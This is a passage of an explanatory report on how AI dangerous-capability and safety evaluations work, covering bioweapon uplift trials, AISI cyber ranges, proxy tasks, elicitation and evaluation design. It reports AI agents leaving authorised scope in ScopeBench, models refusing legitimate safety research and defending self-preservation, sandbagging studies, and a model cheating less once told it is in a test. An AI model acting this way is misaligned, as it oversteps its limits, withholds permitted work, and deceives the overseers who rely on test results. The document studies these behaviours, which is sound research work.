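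Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect a new trial could find more uplift. The trial's result therefore applies to models from the summer of 2025 and shouldn't reassure anyone about the latest ones. But 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed, so a lack of practical skill was an obstacle too.

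The workflow may also have been harder than what a malicious person would need to do. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a low completion rate on a difficult proxy understates the risk. Their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years is a good basis for an opinion, but nobody can check the claim by watching novices try the simplest route.

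### Capture-the-flag exercises

Computer attacks are easier to imitate than biological ones because testers can build a real computer system, let a model break into it, and then delete it. The simplest such test is a capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. A program can grade the result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 such narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills like finding flaws in software and breaking into websites. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, passed 68.6%, and GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%.

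In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find one string, but an attack on a company involves much more. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute wanted something more realistic. Most capture-the-flag exercises use only Linux servers, while companies also run Windows and specialised equipment. The servers usually sit on a flat network where each can reach all the others, so the model does little exploring and meets few dead ends. Few exercises have good monitoring, so the model doesn't have to avoid detection. People also post solutions to public exercises online, so models may have learned them in training.

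### Cyber ranges

A *cyber range* is a simulated network of computers that an attacker has to work through in stages. In AISI's range The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company network. In another, Cooling Tower, it attacks an industrial control system.

The models' order changed when AISI moved from narrow tasks to ranges. In tests AISI reported in spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, which had scored slightly higher on the expert-level tasks, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and had not completed Cooling Tower in AISI's earlier testing. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models firmly, and the version of Mythos Preview had changed. But the results give no reason to assume that the model best at separate steps is also best at combining them.

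These ranges were still easier than many real targets. AISI acknowledges that they lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started each attack inside the network, and it was searching for weaknesses that were known to exist because designers had planted a sequence of them.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, removes part of this advantage because it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

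If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% in this range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. That price matters as much as the success rate, because an attacker who can afford one such attempt can usually afford hundreds.

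Zero Energy still had no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The error probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same head start and failed every time. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because a security team might notice an intruder within five hours and disconnect the affected machines. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability, but means the result doesn't show what the public could do with the released versions.

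According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. That seems reasonable despite the limitations, since many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night. The perfect score also means that AISI needs a harder range, because one that a model solves every time can't show the limit of the model's ability to break into networks.

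Testers can come closer still by using a copy of a real system. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Because nobody had designed the system as a test, its weaknesses were ordinary engineering mistakes. However, AISI staff directed the search, and finding a mistake is only part of an attack.

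More realistic tests can carry more risk. AISI gave agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it, but paused its riskiest tests after agents used that access to act against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### From test results to practical effect

A model that does well in a cyber range may still make little difference in practice. How well tests can predict its practical effect depends partly on whether the model is finding software flaws or exploiting them.

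Exploiting a software flaw means turning it into a working attack. Testers can measure this fairly well with a proxy, because they can supply a known flaw and see whether the attack works. Measuring a practical gain in finding flaws is harder. If a model finds 100 flaws in real software, nobody knows how many it missed, or how many of the 100 an older model or a human expert would have found with the same time and money. Testers need a comparison group to measure the gain, as in a laboratory trial.

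A high score can reflect a real ability whose practical value is still uncertain. Defenders who expect attackers to exploit known flaws sooner should install security updates faster, whether or not models also find more new flaws.

### Measuring the distance between tasks

Evaluators usually choose proxies by judging which harmless tasks look most like the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more systematic method, which would rate every task numerically on features such as its complexity, the expertise and tools it requires, and how easily others could detect it. Their example uses 18 features. A formula then combines two tasks' ratings into a similarity score, giving more weight to the features that matter most in the relevant field.

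Similarity alone doesn't make a proxy valid, so they would also test how well it predicts. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and check whether results on one task predict results on the other. Before using a proxy to draw conclusions about less similar tasks, they would have to show good predictions within a range of similarity that they had set in advance. As an example of a suitable standard, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, where

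R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

"Out-of-sample" means that researchers calculate R² on results they did not use to fit the predictions. An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, and an R² of 0 means the proxy does no better than guessing the average every time.

Such a requirement would clearly be better than judging proxies by appearance, but 0.25 is a low threshold when the risk is a catastrophe. A proxy that just met it would reduce the typical error by only 13%, because √0.75 is about 0.87. If guessing the average uplift ratio were typically wrong by 1.0, the proxy's predictions would typically be wrong by 0.87. If the proxy predicted a ratio of 2 and its errors followed a bell curve, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that the true ratio was 3 or more.

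The appendix to the proposal sets a much weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. That correlation gives an R² of about 0.06, so using the proxy to predict uplift on the target reduces the typical error by only 3%. Evaluators who adopted the proposal would need to decide which standard to use.

The appendix also includes an example in which the proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target task is to plan how to acquire materials with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Using figures assumed for illustration, Vaccaro and colleagues give the two tasks a similarity of 0.78 and the proxy an 88% chance of being valid. The same assumptions would give a proxy with no similarity to its target a 68% chance. They also rate the two tasks as fairly alike in the knowledge they need and least alike in features such as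 detectability and the scale of possible harm, which may matter most when someone is trying to avoid getting caught.

Vaccaro and colleagues say that experiments and experts would have to settle the features, the weights and the formula. Even then, researchers could check predictions only on harmless tasks and perhaps some mildly sensitive ones, and they would have to assume that the same pattern holds for tasks that nobody is allowed to try.

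### PACE and the value of a known answer

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's answers to short, cheap questions could predict its score as an AI agent on long tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software. Testing an agent on these tasks can take days and cost thousands of dollars, but researchers are allowed to do it, so they can measure the score they are trying to predict.

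The researchers started with 14 models, 19 sets of harmless short questions and four harmless agent benchmarks. For each benchmark, their program selected 100 questions on which the models' results tracked their benchmark scores or which captured broad differences between the models. It then fitted an equation to predict the benchmark score from the answers. To test the method fairly, the researchers left out one model, chose the questions and fitted the equation using the other 13, and then predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for all 14 models.

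PACE's predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points and cost roughly a hundredth as much as an equally accurate estimate from running part of the benchmark itself. In Song and colleagues' comparisons of two models, PACE correctly predicted which would score higher 84% of the time. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across the four benchmarks. R² can't exceed the square of this correlation, so it was at most 0.37 on the least predictable benchmark and 0.64 on the most predictable. PACE could therefore meet the 0.25 standard on all four.

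The best predictors were sometimes questions that looked less relevant than others. One of the benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified, involves fixing software from written descriptions, with no images, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict performance on it tested visual understanding. Most of the models could already handle the basic coding questions, so visual puzzles separated the models better.

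This is a problem for a method that judges proxies by similarity, but it also shows the danger of relying on prediction alone. Visual puzzles presumably predict coding scores because developers who build a better model tend to improve both abilities. A developer who trained a model specifically on visual puzzles could raise its predicted coding score without improving its coding. *The Evaluation Trap* distinguishes tests that predict performance from tests that identify the ability behind it, and the visual puzzles only predict performance.

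Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow when a new model differs from the models used for calibration, and they recommend updating that set periodically. The 14 models in their set included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both well behind the frontier by December 2026. For software tasks, developers can run the full benchmark on a few newer models and refit the equation.

### Why nobody can calibrate a proxy for catastrophe

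Fitting PACE's equation requires the true score of every calibration model on the target. For a biological weapon, researchers would need to know how much each of 14 models had increased people's success at building one. They have no such scores and can't obtain even one without running the forbidden test. Real attacks wouldn't provide a usable set either, because they would be rare, investigators might never learn which model an attacker had used, and there would be no comparison group.

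Researchers could instead calibrate questions that are easy to run against the closest harmless proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar equation to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, so researchers would need fewer trials with people. But participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could switch freely between models, so it gives one overall result instead of a score for each model. Fourteen separate trials of the same size would need more than 2,100 participants and take so long that most of the models would be out of date. The equation would also still predict only success at harmless laboratory work.

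The remaining step, from harmless work to actual harm, depends on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' prediction that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The predicted risk rises much less than the uplift, presumably because an outbreak also depends on things such as how many people want to cause one and whether the authorities stop them.

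The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. That makes the estimates easier to use in a decision, but agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Song and colleagues could compare each prediction with a benchmark score, whereas the forecasters have no series of outbreaks they could use to check whether fivefold uplift doubles the risk.

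## Whether a low score shows that a capability is absent

Even a well-chosen proxy task is more informative when a model passes than when it fails. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, an unhelpful prompt or too little time. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

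In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The increase came from better *elicitation*, which is the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or training.

A low score is still some evidence of inability, and its strength depends on how often the test would miss an ability that a model has. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails their test. The chance falls to about 2% if the test would miss the ability one time in ten, but only to 11% if it would miss it half the time. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was close to the best possible, so nobody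 knows the miss rate.

### The premises of an inability argument

A developer who relies on a low score to justify lighter safeguards is making an *inability argument*. It has four premises:

- Any model that could do the real harm would also pass the proxy task.
- The testers' elicitation was close to the best that anyone could manage.
- The model did not hold back.
- Nothing will raise the model's ability after the test.

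A model that fails the proxy cannot do the harm if all four are true, but it might still be dangerous if any is false.

### Proxies that are easier than the harm

Failure on a task is most reassuring when the task is much easier than causing the real harm. In the trial of Claude Opus 4 mentioned earlier, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They did not have to obtain any materials or do any laboratory work. Someone who cannot write a workable plan with a model's help probably cannot carry one out either.

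Easy tests become less useful once models stop failing them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI developers' biological tests. They consider a low score on the standard question sets a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score very ambiguous. By the time of their review, models had matched or passed expert scores on most of those sets.

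Evaluators can switch to harder tests, but a model might fail a very hard test and still be dangerous. Evaluators also tend to judge difficulty by what people find hard. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological threats that people miss. Such a model could fail a task that biologists consider easier and still succeed at the dangerous one.

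### Better tools and longer runs

AI agents often give up before their time runs out. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, November 2026) studied this with a benchmark about exploiting known software flaws. On one group of tasks, the model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 32.4% when each run ended as soon as the model stopped. It scored 53.3% when the researchers told it to continue, and 67.0% when they also improved how it kept track of its work. Every run had the same maximum length.

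The agents often declared a goal impossible before stopping. In about one in seven of these cases, MiMo achieved the goal later in the same run. A model's statement that it cannot do something is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

Progress also slowed as the runs went on, but the improved method reached a higher score within the same number of steps. A plateau may therefore show the limit of one way of running the model rather than the limit of the model itself.

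The scoring rule can also make a capability look weaker or stronger. On a set of creative biology questions, Anthropic reported an average score of 45% for Claude Opus 4, but 81% when it counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That makes sense for biology questions that are hard to check. For software attacks, the best answer is more relevant because an attacker can try each one.

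Evaluators can judge the risk of misuse without finding a model's absolute limit, as long as they are better than the attackers at eliciting its capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially against amateurs, but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. They are more worried about a model that pursues its own goals, because it might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

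### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. Testers can't normally find out how much ability a test missed, so researchers create models with a hidden ability and check whether other methods can recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give strong answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

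Demonstrations from a weaker model improved the locked model but did not bring it to its full ability, so the demonstrations had to be good. This is a serious limitation for a model that can do something no human expert can, because nobody could write a good demonstration.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those two. In the first round, the testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar, one of the two underperforming models.

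In the second round, the testers had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. A single correct demonstration exposed Cedar's hidden ability, but the testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. Oak, the other model that held back, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The testers ran out of time to train it on those, so they became less suspicious of it. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have restored its full performance too.

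The same training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for choosing safeguards, because a model that becomes dangerous after one demonstration needs them whether it was hiding the ability or merely needed an example.

However, demonstrations of other tasks did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Testers therefore needed a correct example of the task they were worried about, which could itself be dangerous if the task involved a biological weapon.

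Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, because it strengthens whichever of the model's own attempts score well. But it has nothing to strengthen if the model never makes a good attempt. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good attempts on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to recover the models' abilities, but training on examples recovered them quickly.

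Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, describe a method that doesn't need dangerous demonstrations. Without retraining a locked model, they adjusted its internal activity to match that of an honest reference. Across eleven models, this recovered at least 94% of the hidden performance, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to work out the adjustment. An adjustment based on school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge.

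But the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, training on examples or reinforcement learning had made the model hold back. Testers who don't know the cause wouldn't know which adjustment to use.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers install from sandbagging that arises from a model's own objectives. The recovery results above come from models with the first kind. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own objectives. These experiments are good evidence that testers can miss an ability completely, but weaker evidence that they could recover one that a model hid because of its own objectives.

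### What outside evaluators can use

The best recovery methods require testers to train a model or alter its internal activity, and outside evaluators often can't do either. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that many evaluators had only *black-box* access, meaning they could only send prompts and read the answers.

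Outside evaluators also had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues also recommend giving evaluators more information, such as the developer's own test results and the tools that worked best.

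Deeper access makes it easier for someone to steal or leak a model's secrets, and longer evaluations can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar precautions common in other industries. Until they do, a low score from an outside evaluator may partly reflect the evaluator's limited access.

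### Changes after the test

A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model. Better tools for GPT-4 Turbo, for example, came after the original benchmark. Attackers can also train a model further if someone steals its weights or the developer publishes them.

Developers try to allow for progress by looking for *precursor* abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones. In 2025, for example, Anthropic used the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a checkpoint. It expected models to reach this checkpoint before they could automate the work of a junior researcher.

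Barnett and Thiergart argue that the warning may never come, because one improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together.

### How developers choose a threshold

The threshold is also an inference. Developers start with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause harm, how, and what help they would need. They then estimate how much ability a model would need to provide that help, and what score on a proxy task would indicate that ability. Nobody has observed the true boundary, which is the level of ability at which a model would make a catastrophe much more likely.

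Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on people without specialist expertise who would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. Anthropic provisionally left out threats that need only a short interaction, but acknowledged that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out alone. It also said it could not base estimates of overall risk on solid real-world statistics.

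For the planning trial, Anthropic set two thresholds for the uplift ratio. A ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Ho and Berg could not find out where these numbers came from. They also noticed that the control group averaged 25%, so a ratio of 5 would require a score of 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, and no model could have reached the upper threshold.

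### A margin of five points

Suppose a developer will add safeguards when a model scores 50% on a proxy task, and the latest model scores 20%. The developer allows 15 points for better elicitation and 10 for growth before the next test. The remaining margin is

50 − 20 − 15 − 10 = 5 points

The calculation makes the assumptions visible, but every number in it except the score is a judgement. MiMo's score rose by almost 35 points when Kang and colleagues changed how they ran it. A gain of that size would take this model past the trigger immediately. Even if elicitation only doubled the score to 40%, the expected growth would use up the remaining margin below the trigger.

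The trigger could be wrong too. If the model actually becomes dangerous at 40%, the margin is minus 5 points. Even if everything else is right, no margin is left if the next test is late and the model gains 15 points instead of 10.

Developers could set the elicitation allowance by giving their testers locked models and measuring how much of the hidden ability the testers recover. A team that usually recovers half of it should set a much larger allowance than a team that recovers nearly all of it. This exercise would not cover an ability that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

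### How the companies' frameworks handle doubt

The margin in Anthropic's 2025 policy, described earlier, required Anthropic to show that a model was safe. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that doubt alone was enough to require stronger safeguards.

The version that took effect in July 2026 relies more on overall arguments. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It publishes Risk Reports on its models' abilities and safeguards. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following all of those recommendations alone.

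This flexibility makes sense when tests go out of date quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has changed its own limits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the February 2026 rewrite, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. The levels describe kinds of harm, so evaluators still have to decide which test results would indicate each level.

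Google DeepMind's 2024 framework explicitly included a *safety buffer*, a gap between the warning signs and the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks at the time also depended on such a gap, even where they did not mention it. The five-point margin above is such a buffer.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model needed these safeguards but "could not rule out the need". A model needs them if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

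The test results were mixed:

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Lines set by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift ratio of 2.53 | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 |
| First long virology task | 83% | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in |
| Second long virology task | 72% | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | Concern from 27 of 33 |

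The planning result was just below the acceptable limit. Participants with Opus 4 averaged 63% and the control group averaged 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Each group had only eight to ten people. If one person in a control group of ten had scored 25 points lower, the ratio would have been 2.8. Experts who questioned the model also found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, although it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

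The argument for acting on this doubt is that wrongly assuming a capability is absent could do more harm than wrongly assuming it is present. The new safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. They required more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic could relax them if further tests showed they were unnecessary, but nobody could undo an attack. Applying them early also gave the company time to find and fix problems before the safeguards were clearly needed.

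Critics can reply that the evidence of danger was weak. The tests did not measure practical laboratory skill or access to equipment, which some experts consider the main obstacles. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the safeguards may have been premature. However, Anthropic didn't have the trial's result in May, and the trial did not rule out a moderate benefit.

A stronger objection is that if tests can never prove an ability is absent, a developer could use "cannot rule out" to justify restricting almost any model. Outsiders could not check the decision if the tests were secret. Developers could reduce this problem by stating in advance which results would let them relax the safeguards.

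Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs build biological weapons. They still considered the precaution largely justified, because the risk was plausible and the tests could not rule it out. That seems right given the modest burden of the safeguards, but the same evidence would be a poor reason to ban the model.

The decision also relied on an inability argument one level higher, because Anthropic had to conclude that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter Level 4 safeguards. Part of the evidence was a two-day assessment by one expert, who found the model about as capable as an earlier model. Opus 4 also scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. By July 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, so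 it still had to argue that the more dangerous ability was absent.

OpenAI faced a similar doubt about cyberattacks in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. A model with that ability could do damage before its release, so waiting for a conclusive test would also have been risky.

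## Testing a language model's prohibitions when it may recognise the test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Developers also train models not to do some of those things, and must then check where the resulting boundary lies. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Evaluators give the model an input and judge whether it responded correctly. Some inputs are openly harmful, such as a request for self-harm instructions. Others come from people who mean no harm but could be harmed themselves, such as someone asking how much of a drug to take.

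The results help Anthropic decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to release with it. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests, and it acknowledges that the claim can be no more reliable than those tests.

### Requests on both sides of the line

Testers can probe a refusal boundary with matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one that only looks harmful. An invented example is "How do I wipe my neighbour's laptop without getting caught?" and "How do I wipe my old laptop before I sell it?" The model should refuse the first and answer the second. A model that refuses both may be reacting to the word "wipe", and one that answers both is ignoring the purpose of the request.

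Testers need to report the two errors separately. Suppose they give 100 pairs to two models:

| Result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 | 5 |
| Correct responses overall | 69.5% | 87.5% |

Model Y has the better overall score but answers 20 times as many harmful requests. In real use, most requests that look harmful are probably innocent. If one in 1,000 were harmful, model X would refuse about 55,000 more innocent requests than model Y out of every 100,000 such requests, and answer 19 fewer harmful ones. The extra refusals would not be justified if the harm were a wiped laptop, but they might be if it were an epidemic.

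Matched pairs of requests show whether a model follows the testers' boundary, but not whether that boundary is correct. If the person labelling the requests mistakenly marks a dangerous one as safe, the model passes the test by answering it.

### Tasks with no authorised solution

An AI agent's limits also include which computers it may enter and what it may change there. Companies hire penetration testers to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them. The contract sets a scope, which states what the testers may touch. Leaving the scope can be a crime. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stay within a scope when they can't finish the job without leaving it.

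In each of the 30 tasks, an agent has to recover a secret code from a simulated web application. One version of the task has no scope restrictions and measures ability. The other version puts the only route that works out of scope, so an agent that returns the code must have broken the rules.

For example, one agent has an ordinary account on a company's helpdesk and has to check whether the account can read a code in a restricted support ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket but must not change who owns it. Opening the ticket directly fails, but an internal function would let the agent assign the ticket to itself and read the code. In one unrestricted run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to open the ticket directly, then used the function. In some restricted runs, agents found the same function and stopped.

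Failing to return the code proves much less, because an agent can break the rules and still not find it. A second AI model therefore acted as a judge, reading the full record of every restricted run without a returned code and looking for forbidden actions. These are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Returned the code, no scope | Returned the code, restricted | Stayed within the scope |
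|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% |

The eight models together left the scope in 558 of 1,440 restricted runs (39%), a high rate of unsafe acceptance. The returned codes prove only 227 of these violations. In 46 other runs, the agent obtained the code but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents realise that they had gone out of scope and then search for a permitted solution until they ran out of turns. In the remaining 285 runs, the agent took a forbidden action that didn't lead to the code.

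Counting only completed tasks would make Opus 4.8 look more restrained than it was. Its completion rate fell from 81% to 9% when the scope applied, but it also left the scope in 37 of the 163 restricted runs in which it didn't return the code. Trinity stayed within the scope most often, though it may sometimes have lacked the skill to reach the boundary.

The judge also made mistakes. An expert checked 100 of the runs without a returned code. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 violations the judge had reported and found none in the 50 runs the judge had cleared. Correcting for the false alarms raises Opus 4.8's score from 70% to 77%. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 6% of the cleared runs could still contain a violation. People don't always agree on what counts as a violation either. When five experts labelled an earlier set of 100 runs, they were unanimous on only 68.

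Caldwell and colleagues call the study a pilot. They treat their violation rates as an upper bound for real tasks, because those usually have an authorised solution. All 30 tasks concern web applications, and the scoring counts a trivial breach the same as a long and destructive one. Stating the scope more formally made no consistent difference, so they recommend technical barriers and monitoring as well as clear instructions. ScopeBench measures unsafe acceptance but not needless exclusion, so an agent that refused even the authorised steps would get a perfect score for staying within the scope.

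### Refusing legitimate work

AISI came across needless exclusion while testing whether models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). AISI placed each model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant and asked it to help monitor or change the behaviour of another model, or of itself. One task was to make models less inclined to preserve themselves. The assistant could sabotage the work by, for instance, doing it badly on purpose.

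Tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. They sometimes objected that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, or that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

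Similar refusals happened in the researchers' real work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format some text because the text described the study's scenarios. The formatting was harmless, so this was clearly an error. It is harder to say whether a model should refuse to help retrain itself, and we can't determine that from the refusal rate.

Refusals also weaken the sabotage result, because a model that declines a task gives no evidence about whether it would have sabotaged the task after accepting it.

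### Why recognising a test matters

Unlike a pressure vessel, a language model may behave differently if it believes it is in a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its belief, that somebody is testing it. The secret codes in ScopeBench resemble those in capture-the-flag exercises, so a model could recognise the test. Caldwell and colleagues don't know which way this would bias their results. An agent might be more careful than it would be with a real client, or it might treat the task as a game and cross boundaries it would otherwise respect. If it is more careful, their upper bound could be too low.

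Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests. It breaks a rule at rate *r₁* when it believes it is in a test and at rate *r₂* when it doesn't. Testers then observe

a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₂

If the model recognises 90% of tests, never breaks the rule in those, and breaks it in 1% of the rest, the testers see a rate of 0.1%. In real use, if the model never suspects a test, the rate is 1%, ten times what the testers saw.

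If the model recognises every test, *a* is 1 and *r₂* drops out of the formula. A model that always keeps the rule and a model that keeps it only in tests would then produce identical records, as the vessels do in worlds A and B.

A small experiment suggests that such a gap exists in one current model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. With the same line, Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a larger set of tempting tasks, yet it still exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

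Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Some models may therefore fail safety tests because they misunderstand what the testers want.

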